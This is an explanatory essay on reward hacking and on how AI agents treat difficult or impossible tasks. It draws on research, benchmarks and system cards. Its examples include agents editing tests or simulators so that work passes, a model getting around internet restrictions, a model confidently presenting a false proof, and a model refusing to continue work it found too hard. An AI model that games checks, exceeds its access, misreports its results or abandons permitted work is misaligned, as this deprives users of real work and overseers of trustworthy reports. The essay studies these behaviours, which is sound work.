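The AI researchers Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined giving an agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it choose what it observes. An agent that wants a high reward signal will use the box to show itself the highest possible reward, but an agent that wants knowledge has no use for the box, because it can't learn anything from observations it has chosen itself.

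An agent that values the signal would hack it, as Bach predicted, but it would not necessarily become idle afterwards. It would still have reason to protect the signal, because someone might reset the agent or switch it off. Ring and Orseau argued that, under reasonable assumptions, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box would behave exactly like an agent whose only task was to survive.

Suppose the hacked signal gives the agent one unit of reward a day until someone switches the agent off, and the chance of that is 1 in 100 each day. The agent can expect about 100 units in total. If better defences reduced the daily risk to 1 in 10,000, it could expect about 10,000. It therefore has as much reason as the chess robot to gather resources and protect itself. Because no defence is ever perfect, this work is as endless as the task the agent avoided by cheating.

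An agent that cared only about the next few minutes would have no reason to gather power to protect its reward signal, because a threat next week would not matter to it. An agent might also wreck its own circuits by driving the signal too high. But if it planned ahead, it could first build another system to look after the signal, and that system might keep gathering power on the broken agent's behalf.

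The agent would not deliberately tamper with its own estimate of the danger to become certain that it will survive, though this seems easier than protecting the signal. It would judge the plan by its present estimate, which implies that a false belief in its own safety does nothing to protect the signal. The chess robot rejects a false count for the same reason. The agent might still make the change by accident, if it didn't realise that the program it was editing was its own.

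### Does training on reward produce an agent that wants it?

Developers train many AI systems by giving them a numerical reward and making the behaviour that led to high reward more likely. Alexander Turner argues in the essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that such a system need not end up wanting reward. For example, a robot rewarded each time it puts a piece of rubbish in a bin might come to value clean floors, full bins or something else that usually went with the reward, because training strengthens whatever made it bin the rubbish. If the robot never tampered with its reward during training, then training never strengthened a tendency to tamper. If it later discovered that it could set its own reward to the maximum, that knowledge alone would give it no motive to do so.

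People are a rough comparison. Most people know that drugs can stimulate the brain's reward system with far less effort than a doctorate, but many still choose the doctorate.

Turner's argument does not rule out training that produces an agent that wants reward. A system that practises on thousands of different tasks might learn the general aim of scoring well, because that aim is useful in all of them. If it cheats during training and is not caught, training will also strengthen the cheating.

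Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that, in a small number of training episodes, there were signs inside the model that it was reasoning about how a grader would score its work, although none of this appeared in its written reasoning. In about 0.05% of episodes, the model tried to get round restrictions on its internet access, and in about 0.01% it succeeded and found data that gave it a shortcut. Each time, it used the access only to complete the task, so it was cheating to finish its work rather than to secure a reward and then stop working. But an agent that wanted high scores might behave in the same way if finishing tasks was its best way of getting them.

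### Hackable rewards as a safety valve

David Manheim has suggested that easily hacked rewards might protect people. An AI has to become very capable during training before it can be a serious threat, and one that learns to hack its reward early has no need to become more capable. Researchers who prevent the easy hacks would remove this protection. Manheim concludes that moderate progress in AI safety could be far more dangerous than very little, though he considers this the most speculative part of his argument.

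The protection would probably not last. A system that hacks its reward instead of working is useless to its developers, so they would shut it down, close the loophole and train another. They would do this for commercial reasons, even without help from safety researchers. Each round would make the remaining hacks harder to find, so the first system to get past all the defences might already be very capable.

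Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, agree that most known cases of hacking have been benign, but expect this to change as systems improve. They study an agent that knows its environment well and maximises a fixed score. The score depends only on outcomes and only approximates what the agent's designers want. They prove that, under certain conditions, almost any score of this kind leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. To prevent this, the designers would have to build more information about their preferences into the score than is practical.

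One of their illustrations is a humanoid robot. If an untrained neural network controls its joints, the robot falls over and does no harm. If the robot is superintelligent and maximises a random function of what its camera sees, it may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable to get the highest-scoring images. An agent whose only goal is to get certain camera images can therefore be much more dangerous than an incapable one.

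In another illustration, a coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid and is scored on how few outages occur and whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. It has taken a shortcut, much as Bach would predict, and the public now faces a serious risk of a blackout.

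Marklund and colleagues also show that, under the same conditions, an agent with the right amount of capability would produce valuable results. Their argument therefore applies only to agents above some level of capability, and nobody knows how closely real systems will fit the model. Still, the argument is a reason not to rely on hacking to keep a superintelligence harmless.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

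Nobody can yet test the superintelligent agents that the theorem is about, but researchers have measured how often current models cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks that they could complete only by cheating. The tasks came from two existing collections, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench. SWE-bench uses problems from real software projects with many files, while LiveCodeBench uses self-contained algorithm problems. Each task has a written specification and a set of tests that check the program.

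The experimenters changed the tests so that they contradicted the specification. In the "one-off" version of a task, one test expects a wrong answer. For example, if the specification asks for a program that recognises prime numbers, a test might require it to classify 7 as not prime. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different answers to the same question. The experimenters told the models to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if the tests contradicted it, so a model could pass only by cheating. For SWE-bench, they also confirmed that neither the original correct solution nor the unaltered code could pass, which left 349 tasks in each version.

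OpenAI's GPT-5, the most capable model in the study, cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting tasks, its cheating rate and that of an older OpenAI model, o3, depended heavily on the instructions:

| Conflicting tasks | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, loose instructions | over 85% | over 85% |
| LiveCodeBench, strict instructions | 1% | 33% |
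| SWE-bench, strict instructions | 54% | 49% |
| SWE-bench, with an option to stop | 9% | 12% |

An agent that only wanted to pass the tests would have cheated whenever it could, because honest work had no chance of success. The strict instructions made cheating no harder and honest success no more likely, yet under them GPT-5 almost stopped cheating on LiveCodeBench. Letting models end the attempt by asking for a person to look at the task greatly reduced cheating by both OpenAI models, which suggests that they cheated partly because they had no easy way to quit. This option made much less difference to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

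The models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. Zhong and colleagues suggest that, on a complicated task, a model may have to spend time understanding the code even to cheat. If so, harder tasks also made cheating harder, and the theorem depends on the difference in difficulty between honest work and cheating. The experiment can't measure where a model would switch from honest work to cheating, because none of the tasks could be completed honestly.

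More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. This decline among Anthropic's models seems to have continued with Mythos Preview, which cheated less than every earlier Claude model in Anthropic's own test with impossible coding tasks, whether or not the instructions discouraged cheating. Greater ability may let a model find more hacks, but training affects whether it uses them.

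These experiments also took place after training, when passing a test no longer earned the model any reward. So they show that models have learned to satisfy the checks they can see, sometimes against clear instructions. They don't show that the models value a reward signal, and none of the models wireheaded.

### Cheating that hides ability

Cheating also makes it harder to find out which tasks a model can do honestly. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, had this problem in June 2026 when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

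METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, to get a better result. It detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. The estimate depends on how one counts those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
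|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left on several of the long tasks, so the model appears to have cheated every time it tried them. We would expect this from the theorem if long tasks are the hardest to do honestly. But nobody knows how many of them the model could have completed without cheating, so scoring a cheating attempt as either a failure or a success requires a guess about whether the model would have succeeded honestly. METR also believes that how the tasks and prompts are worded can affect how often a model cheats.

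All such figures count only the cheating that testers notice. Zhong and colleagues had other AI models review records of known cheating, and the models caught 86% to 89% of it on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR could become more worried if later models appeared to cheat much less, since those models might only have learned to hide it. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's account before publication, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

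### Signs of desperation

Experiments on models' internal activity suggest another reason why failure can lead to cheating. For Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded which pattern of internal activity went with each emotion, so they could look for the same patterns while the model did other work.

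On a coding task with requirements that no honest solution could meet, the pattern for "desperate" was weak at first. It grew stronger with each failure, rose sharply when the model considered cheating, and faded once a cheating solution passed the tests. To test whether the pattern was a cause of cheating, the researchers artificially strengthened it across a set of similar tasks. The model cheated more, and it cheated less when they strengthened the pattern for "calm" instead. With the "desperate" pattern strengthened, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning still looked composed and methodical. Anthropic stresses that these results don't show whether the model feels anything.

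The same "desperate" pattern appeared in Mythos Preview when it repeatedly failed at a task, and in some cases the pattern grew stronger before the model hacked its reward. Anthropic describes a case in which the model was asked to prove an algebraic inequality that has no proof. The model soon noticed that the problem was underspecified but tried to prove it anyway. The pattern grew stronger as its attempts failed, and stayed strong after the model said it was giving up but kept trying. The pattern weakened when the model settled for a trivial special case, which it then reworked 56 times before confidently presenting an incorrect proof.

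In another case, the model had to answer a simple question, but the tool it needed returned no output. It made 847 attempts, trying increasingly exotic workarounds as the "desperate" pattern gradually strengthened, and then drafted and redrafted an apology. These are single examples, so they don't show how often this happens. But here a highly capable model neither recognised that its efforts were futile nor found an easy way to fake success.

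Experiments on present models can't settle whether an ideal agent that compared every option by its expected reward would behave as Bach predicted. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 is not that kind of agent. Strengthening its "calm" pattern made it cheat less, even though the honest task became no easier and cheating no harder.

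## Whether a capable system would value difficulty for its own sake

An agent that cheats treats difficulty only as a drawback, but people often seek it out. They climb mountains that have a cable car to the top, and they struggle with crosswords although tomorrow's newspaper will print the answers. If a very capable system also valued difficulty, premise 2 would be false of it, because effort on a task it could never finish might still give it something it valued.

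### Choosing the harder way

The philosopher Bernard Suits made voluntary difficulty central to his definition of games in *The Grasshopper* (1978). A golfer wants the ball to be in the hole. The easiest method is to carry it there, but the rules make golfers hit it with a club from hundreds of metres away. On Suits's definition, a player aims at a result using only the means that the rules allow, even though the rules forbid more efficient ones, and accepts those rules because they make the activity possible. He summarised playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

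A game differs from an ordinary inconvenience in the player's reason for accepting the rules. A courier taking medicine to a hut on a summit might walk because the cable car has broken down. Walking is inefficient, but she isn't playing a game, because she would take the cable car if it were running. A climber ignores the cable car even when it is running, because riding it wouldn't be climbing.

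Suppose a courier and a climber each value reaching a summit at 10. The cable car gets there 99% of the time and the climb succeeds 60% of the time, so the cable car has an expected value of 9.9 and the climb 6. The courier values only the result and takes the cable car. If the climber also gets 5 from the climbing itself, the climb is worth 11 to her, so she climbs. If a rockfall closes the summit, the courier has no reason to set out, but the climber can still expect 5 from climbing.

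An agent that values only results has no reason to accept a rule whose sole effect is to make those results less likely. It may still obey rules if breaking them brings a penalty or if the rules are part of the result it values. The goal of Omohundro's chess robot is to win at chess, so it has reason to follow the rules, because knocking the opponent's king off the board is not a win, but it would never give up its queen to make the game more interesting.

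Suits also imagined a utopia in which machines meet every need and computers already hold every scientific answer. Someone there who wanted to do research would have to decide not to look the answers up, and would be choosing a problem because it was hard. Bach's AI, which takes the easiest route to its reward, would look up the answers at once.

### Playing to win and playing for the struggle

In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two kinds of play, which can occur in the same game. In achievement play, the player cares about winning. In striving play, the player wants the struggle and temporarily adopts the goal of winning because the struggle requires it. A striving player can drop that goal when the game ends and not mind much who won.

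Two evenly matched friends play the same board game every week, and one finds a guide to a strategy that the other could never beat. An achievement player has good reason to read it, but a striving player has a reason not to, because easy wins would spoil the games. Both kinds of player try equally hard during a game, so only her choice about the guide would show which kind she is.

The chess robot is an achievement player, so it would read the guide and buy more computers to improve its chances of winning. A striving system would be harder to predict, because it might turn down such help. It might also be content to fail. Nguyen points to games such as Twister, in which players put their hands and feet on coloured spots until somebody falls over. Falling is the fun part, but only if everyone was really trying to stay up.

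This is the clearest case against premise 2, since the player gets what they wanted from the failure itself. But a striving player needs a goal, and it is hard to try for a result one knows to be impossible, so people aim for something more achievable. For example, in versions of Tetris that choose the pieces at random, every player who goes on long enough must lose. The mathematician Heidi Burgiel proved in 1997 that a long enough run of alternating S-shaped and Z-shaped pieces ends any game, and random choice eventually produces such a run. People still play because they can try to last longer or score more than before.

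A striving system could treat an unsolvable problem the same way if the problem allowed partial progress. It could try to narrow the range of possible values for a Ramsey number, or add positions to the database of solved chess endgames. Guessing a 128-bit key allows no such progress, so even a system that valued difficulty for its own sake would probably find some hopeless tasks not worth doing.

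A capable system that valued difficulty might also find most human games too easy. It could make them harder by accepting a handicap, as strong Go players and golfers do against weaker opponents. Or its taste for difficulty could lead it to unsolved problems, which it would avoid according to the original argument.

### Where a taste for play could come from

Nothing so far gives a reason to expect an AI to be like the climber. Isaksen and colleagues think there is a significant chance that superintelligences would play, though they acknowledge the view that minds far beyond ours would have outgrown play or would play only with each other. They give three reasons why superintelligences might play.

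A superintelligence might want to play games because its programmers deliberately built in that wish, or because it developed out of a successful general game-playing program and kept that program's desire for games. If the first superintelligence instead began as a detailed simulation of a human brain and then improved itself, it might keep a human love of play, perhaps in an altered form.

Both reasons depend on a system's history and have little to do with its intelligence, which fits the orthogonality thesis. They therefore support no general prediction. A superintelligence with a different history might have no interest in games. Even a descendant of a game-playing program might be an achievement player, since programmers usually train such programs to win, not to enjoy a close match.

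Their third reason, learning, applies more widely. Most mammals and many birds play. Cats play with captured mice, and ravens in Alaska slide down snowy roofs. Young animals that play at fighting practise a dangerous skill in relative safety. A system trying to improve its own abilities could likewise practise on artificial problems, where a mistake does little harm. Isaksen and colleagues note that a safe environment with tasks of the right difficulty is close to a game.

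This gives play an instrumental value, which would disappear once the system had nothing left to learn from it. But the animal examples suggest how an instrumental value can turn into a final one. A raven playing on a roof almost certainly doesn't know it is learning. Evolution seems to have favoured animals that enjoy such practice, so the raven plays for enjoyment even on days when it learns nothing. Training might do something similar to an AI, much as it led the agent in Thorstad's example to value keys as well as the chests they opened. Whether it would is an empirical question that the comparison with animals cannot settle.

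A system that liked to play might be unpleasant to play with. Isaksen and colleagues think it might use games to study people, because it could find our behaviour as hard to predict in detail as we find that of much simpler organisms. They also describe "domination games", such as bullfighting and hunting, in which one side suffers and may have no choice about taking part. They think such games would be a serious danger if superintelligences ever played them with us.

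### An agent that wants to learn

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has a detailed theory of how an artificial agent could enjoy learning. Isaksen and colleagues use it to support their third reason, and they compare it with the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that children seek out tasks they can do only partly or only with help. Schmidhuber's theory also makes more precise the view that games stop being fun when the player stops learning.

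Schmidhuber's agent has two parts. A *model* predicts what the agent will observe, and a *controller* chooses what the agent does. They work together in a cycle:

1. The controller picks an activity, and the agent records what it observes.
2. The agent measures how badly its present model predicts the record.
3. A learning program uses the record to improve the model.
4. The agent measures how badly the improved model predicts the same record.
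5. The controller receives the difference as a reward, and learns to pick activities that produce more of it.

The reward for an activity is therefore

error of the old model − error of the new model

with both errors measured on the same observations. (In Schmidhuber's own version, the error is the number of bits needed to store the observations, so learning means finding a shorter description of them.) The agent gets nothing for being right or for being wrong. It gets a reward only while its predictions are improving.

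Consider an agent that can spend each hour on tic-tac-toe, on chess or on watching random dots on a screen. Suppose that its error at tic-tac-toe starts at 8 and halves with every hour of practice. Its error at chess starts at 100 and falls by 1% an hour. Its error at predicting the dots is 100 and never falls, because they have no pattern. An hour's practice then earns these rewards:

| Hour spent on the activity | Tic-tac-toe | Chess | Random dots |
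|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0 |

The agent plays tic-tac-toe for about three hours and then switches to chess. It would take 69 hours of chess before another hour of tic-tac-toe was worth as much as another hour of chess. The agent never chooses to watch the dots, but if it had started with a false belief about them, such as that most were white, it would have watched them until it corrected the mistake.

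Rewarding improvement matters because an agent that sought out whatever it predicted worst would come to prefer the dots to chess. Both start with the same error, but chess gets easier to predict with practice, so this agent would soon turn to the dots and stay there. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows only static.

In this example the agent spends nearly all its time on chess, which it will probably never solve, and drops the trivial game and the impossible prediction. Dropping the prediction seems to support the argument that a capable agent leaves hopeless tasks alone, but this agent will work on a task it can't finish as long as it is learning from the attempt. It would also stop working on many tasks it could finish, because it had nothing more to learn from them.

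Quitting a task because there is nothing more to learn from it differs from quitting because it is hopeless, as Sam Loyd's impossible version of the 15-puzzle shows. Someone who didn't know the proof could learn a good deal by trying the puzzle and failing. She would notice that the last two tiles always end up in the wrong order, and she might work out why. After that, she would have nothing more to learn from the puzzle. A learner may therefore quit before knowing that a task is impossible, if it no longer learns from its failures, or continue for a while after finding out, if it is still learning from them.

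### When exploring no longer pays

Schmidhuber's agent values learning for its own sake. Many agents would learn only to get something else, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in the essay *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) that these agents would stop exploring sooner than people expect. Boredom pushes humans towards new things even when the old ones are still good. An agent that explored only for gain would search until it found the best available option, then keep choosing it.

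Suppose an agent has a machine that produces 6 units a day of something it values. It also has an untested machine that produces either 10 units a day or nothing, with equal probability, and one day's trial will show which. If the agent has N days left, keeping the old machine gives it 6N units. Trying the new one gives it 10N if the machine works. If the machine doesn't work, the agent loses a day and gets 6(N − 1). The trial is therefore worth

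½ × 10N + ½ × 6(N − 1) = 8N − 3

This is more than 6N whenever N is at least 2, so an agent with more than a day left should make the trial. After that, it knows which machine is better and has no reason to vary its routine, even with a million days left.

Yudkowsky's argument weakens the idea that a superintelligence would play in order to learn, because play would end when further learning stopped being useful. It also weakens the prediction that a superintelligence would get tired of a hopeless problem.

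He may underestimate how long exploration could remain useful. His example has only two machines, and one trial is enough to learn everything unknown about them. A real agent would face a huge number of possible technologies and mathematical methods, and it could rarely be sure that no better one existed. It might therefore find exploration worthwhile for a very long time, but that wouldn't make it like exploring.

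Giving an agent a direct reward for learning avoids this problem but creates another. Yudkowsky has objected that an agent built on Schmidhuber's proposal could manufacture its own discoveries. It could build a device that prints a million apparently random bits and then reveals a short key that decodes them into a simple pattern. Before it sees the key, the agent needs about a million bits to store the sequence. Afterwards it may need only a few hundred, which is enormous progress by the theory's measure. It could repeat this every day with a new key.

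This is the learning agent's version of reward hacking. An open mathematical problem might produce one real insight in a decade, while the device produces a huge reward every morning. An agent that valued learning by the drop in its prediction error would have good reason to ignore both hard problems and human games. To prevent this, its designers would have to specify which discoveries count, which is much harder than measuring that drop.

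### What models choose when they can pick the task

Researchers can measure whether present systems prefer hard tasks, at least when the systems give up nothing by choosing them. For its system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a language model to write 3,600 tasks. Of these, 3,170 were based on common uses of its models, such as coding and creative writing, and the other 430 covered less common subjects, including harmful requests and tasks that let the model explore a topic of its choice.

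Anthropic then showed each model two tasks at a time and asked it to complete the one it preferred. From these choices, Anthropic calculated a rating for every task, the way chess federations rate players from wins and losses. Another language model scored the tasks on seven qualities, including difficulty, which ranged from 0 for a question with a one-word answer to 10 for research-level work.

Harmlessness, helpfulness and difficulty predicted the models' choices best. Mythos Preview's preferences correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of the three other Claude models compared, and the correlation seemed to grow as models became more capable. Difficulty also correlated strongly with novelty (0.76) and complexity (0.83), so a model drawn to novel or complex tasks would have seemed to like difficult ones too. Anthropic interprets the result as a preference for substantive tasks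 over trivial ones.

Follow-up tests support that interpretation. Mythos Preview liked inventing musical, mathematical or ecological systems as much as it liked inventing languages. It liked the language task much less when Anthropic reduced it to making a simple vocabulary list. Some of the model's favourite tasks were not especially hard, such as helping a worried owner understand an old dog's blood tests before a call to the vet.

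Anthropic also reworded the question, asking which task seemed most enjoyable or most engaging, or asking more casually. The resulting rankings had correlations of 0.73 to 0.89. But Mythos Preview's ranking of the tasks by helpfulness correlated at only 0.48 with its ranking by preference. It once chose to develop an art experience about an animal's sensory world over a cheap water filter, although it described the filter as more useful. So its choices did not simply follow its own judgement of what would help people most.

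Anthropic's experiment is evidence that the model responds to more than usefulness, but it doesn't show that the model values difficulty for its own sake. The experiment compared tasks that led to different results, so it cannot separate a taste for difficulty from an interest in the subject. A test closer to Suits's definition of a game would offer the model two ways to get the same result, one of them harder for no practical reason. A climber who values difficulty would sometimes choose the harder way, but someone who merely likes interesting subjects might not.

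Mythos Preview also gave up nothing it obviously valued by choosing the harder task, since it had to do one of the two. A person who picks a hard problem gives up an evening, and an agent with a limited budget gives up other work. Choosing the harder of two required tasks is therefore weak evidence about whether a system would spend scarce resources on difficulty if it could save them for something else.

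Mythos Preview sometimes gave up on hard tasks despite liking them. Several users inside Anthropic reported that it had abandoned a task as too difficult, stated that it did not wish to continue, and maintained this after several more exchanges. Anthropic's monitoring missed these cases, and the company thinks they may not be isolated incidents.

### Whether the pattern held

In June 2026 Anthropic improved the method for its system card on Claude Mythos 5. Besides rating a large set of tasks, it wrote families of tasks that differed in only one quality, such as difficulty. It then measured how often a model preferred each version to other tasks from a standard set. This made any change in preference with difficulty much less likely to reflect novelty or some other quality.

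With this method, Mythos 5 had the strongest overall preference for difficulty of any model tested, slightly ahead of Mythos Preview. But for every model, preference rose from very easy to moderately hard tasks, then fell as tasks approached the top of the difficulty scale.

Later system cards repeated the measurement. Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 in July and, in September, Anthropic published them for Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards:

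| Model | Preference on the difficulty scale |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Prefers the easiest versions to the hardest |
| Claude Opus 5 | No clear preference between the easiest and the hardest |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Clearly prefers the hardest to the easiest, though liking falls at the top |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Slightly prefers harder tasks, but dislikes the hardest more than Mythos 5 does |

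The preference for difficulty did not keep growing with ability. Opus 5 is much stronger than Opus 4.8 and more willing to choose hard tasks, which fits the earlier trend. But Mythos 5.1 outperforms Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's tests of ability and has a weaker preference for difficulty, the opposite of what one would expect if greater capability alone produced that preference. Something about how Anthropic trained each model probably matters more, although the system cards do not identify it.

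Schmidhuber and Vygotsky would lead us to expect roughly this kind of curve, which peaks in the middle, since a learner gains most from tasks it has partly mastered. But the models were not choosing tasks in order to learn. Doing a task for a user does not change a model's permanent settings, so it cannot make the model better at later tasks the way practice improves a chess player. If the curve does reflect a learner's taste, the model must have acquired that taste earlier, perhaps from human writing or from its training on practice problems. A taste acquired from human writing would resemble the second reason Isaksen and colleagues give, inheritance from people, except that it would come from text instead of a copy of a brain.

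A simpler explanation is that a model avoids the hardest tasks because it expects to do them badly and prefers to be useful. One could test this by telling the model that an expert will check and finish whatever it leaves undone. If it then chose the hardest tasks more often, expecting an unhelpful result was probably part of the reason it had avoided them. If it still avoided them, one would have to look for another explanation.

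Two other results come closer to what Suits described. For Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, preference rose with how much invention a task required and did not fall even at the top of the scale. Their preference for invention seems less limited than their preference for difficulty. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 appeared to like "puzzle-like constraints". It rated some tasks much higher than earlier models did, including a puzzle whose answer is the puzzle itself and a history of physics in which Newton's *Principia* never existed. Such constraints serve no practical purpose, and removing them would destroy the task. But they came with the request, so the result doesn't show that Opus 5 would impose one on itself.

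None of these experiments tested impossible tasks. The scale stops at research-level work, which may be unsolved, but no score on it means that a task has no solution. Extending the falling part of the curve would not reliably predict what the models would do with impossible tasks, because such tasks often look easy. Loyd's puzzle seems to require only exchanging two tiles, and a model that didn't know the proof might place it low on the scale. If the model then chose the puzzle, it would be choosing it for its apparent difficulty, so the choice would not show its attitude to hopeless work.

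### Agents with nothing they have to do

Someone other than the model wrote the tasks in all of Anthropic's comparisons, whereas Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, set no tasks. He gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI a memory for notes and a way to message a human operator, and told them they could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. At the end of each cycle, the model wrote a note to itself, which became the starting point for the next cycle.

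In seven of the 18 runs, the model set up a project and worked on it. In four, it ran experiments on its own thinking, and in the other seven it developed philosophical ideas about its own nature. All six runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 were projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 were philosophical. Only xAI's Grok 4 produced one run of each kind.

One o3 run gives an idea of how much work a model could invent for itself when nobody has asked for it or is going to use it. The model began by recalling how ants leave scent trails to find short routes. It then designed an algorithm with a second kind of scent that marks routes to avoid, worked out when the algorithm would be stable, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it went through the code step by step in its reasoning and found four bugs.

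Some models took up questions that may have no answer. One Claude Opus 4.1 run started with the ancient puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, then moved on to what kind of consciousness the model might have. An agent that avoided unsolvable problems would be unlikely to start there. But the run had no other work to give up, and even under the original argument, an agent in that position could try almost anything.

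A Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran an experiment that relates more clearly to difficulty. It predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to send a message about predictability, but it read its own notes first. It then planned an easier task, which was to predict only whether its next action would be internal, such as using its memory, or external, such as sending a message. A learner looking for tasks within its reach might make the same choice, but so might a system that simply wanted to succeed.

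One Grok 4 run investigated creativity by working under constraints it had set for itself, and some of the models that studied their own thinking chose to work without one of their tools to see what would happen. The models accepted these unnecessary obstacles for an instrumental reason, to find something out, whereas Suits's player accepts the rules for the sake of the activity they make possible.

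In the 18 runs, no model behaved like a single-goal agent that would take over a planet. None asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools or tried to keep running after its session. This is only mildly reassuring, because the models could do little except write notes and send messages, and they had no demanding goal that more resources would have helped them reach.

The instructions also make it hard to treat the results as the models' own preferences, because Szeider described each model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it must choose what to explore. He ran the models on settings that allow little randomness in their output, so it is less surprising that three runs with the same model often turned out alike. He attributes the patterns mainly to training and does not claim that the models are conscious. The models date from mid-2025, and newer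 ones may behave differently.

The experiment could not show whether a model would rather have done nothing, because the software started each cycle as soon as the last one finished and the model had no way to end the run. It also did not show whether the models would have become bored. Szeider's substitute for boredom was a notice that the software sent when a model's successive notes became too similar. The model could ignore the notice, and the software rarely sent it over ten cycles.

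## What current systems do with tasks they cannot complete

Szeider's models had no set task and no way to end a run. Other researchers have recorded whether AI systems stop when given tasks they cannot complete. They can easily count how often a system stops, but finding out why is much harder.

*Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent, a language model that can act, for instance by running programs, and see the results. The agent has to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. If it hands over five records and ends the session, it may have worked out that the other six never existed, run out of room for its answer, or checked its work carelessly and concluded that it had finished. If it is still searching an hour later, it may not have noticed anything wrong, or it may have written in its notes that there were only ever five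 records and carried on regardless.

A useful study needs evidence of what the agent noticed as well as a record of when it stopped. An agent that stops because it has run out of space behaves as the original argument predicts, but this doesn't support premise 1, that a capable agent can tell which tasks it cannot complete. An agent may also satisfy premise 1 by noting that the records it is searching for never existed, yet waste effort by continuing to search.

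### The 2025 dispute over shorter thinking

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper from Apple, reported that several of these models wrote less working once a puzzle became too hard for them. The researchers used four puzzles that they could enlarge step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

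Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, dropping almost to zero beyond a size that differed by model. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew up to about that size, then wrote less, although most attempts were well below the length limit. This decline in reasoning was steepest in OpenAI's o3-mini and milder in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) describes and tests two objections raised by critics. The first is that an answer has to list every move, so the solution to a large Hanoi puzzle may not fit in the space a model has, and the model might cut its work short even if it knew the method. The second is that some of the puzzles had no solution.

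The impossible puzzles were river crossings. Several actors, each with a human agent, have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless their own agent is there too. A boat with four or more seats can get any number of pairs across. A two-seat boat can get at most three pairs across and a three-seat boat at most five, so six pairs cannot cross with three seats.

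Six pairs cannot cross in a three-seat boat because, whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor has to be on the same bank as their own agent. The group can therefore get at most three pairs to the far bank, for example by sending three actors and then their three agents. Somebody then has to bring the boat back. One person returning alone would break up a pair, so a whole pair has to go (or all three agents, which undoes the progress). That leaves two pairs across and four waiting. The four waiting agents cannot all fit in the boat, so the next trip can take only one pair, and the group is back where it was. With five pairs, only three agents are waiting, and they can cross together. A four-seat boat avoids the problem because it can take two pairs over and bring one back.

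Shojaee and colleagues originally used a three-seat boat for groups of six or more pairs. They have since removed those groups, along with the Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks, and replied that their findings stand. Most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings. On the eight-disk Hanoi puzzle, models typically made their first illegal move after 40 or 50 of the 255 moves, long before they could have run out of space. These replies address accuracy well but don't explain why the models wrote less.

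The impossible crossings could have been the best test of premise 1 in the set, because a capable solver can prove that they have no solution. But the researchers analysed only answers in the requested format, and a simulator checked each list of moves, so a model that correctly answered that six pairs can never cross would have received no credit.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each version. To avoid the length limit, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time and began each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so the length limit cannot fully explain the failures. Its total use of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, also fell on these puzzles. The researchers take this as a sign that the model holds back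 from a problem it "implicitly deems unsolvable".

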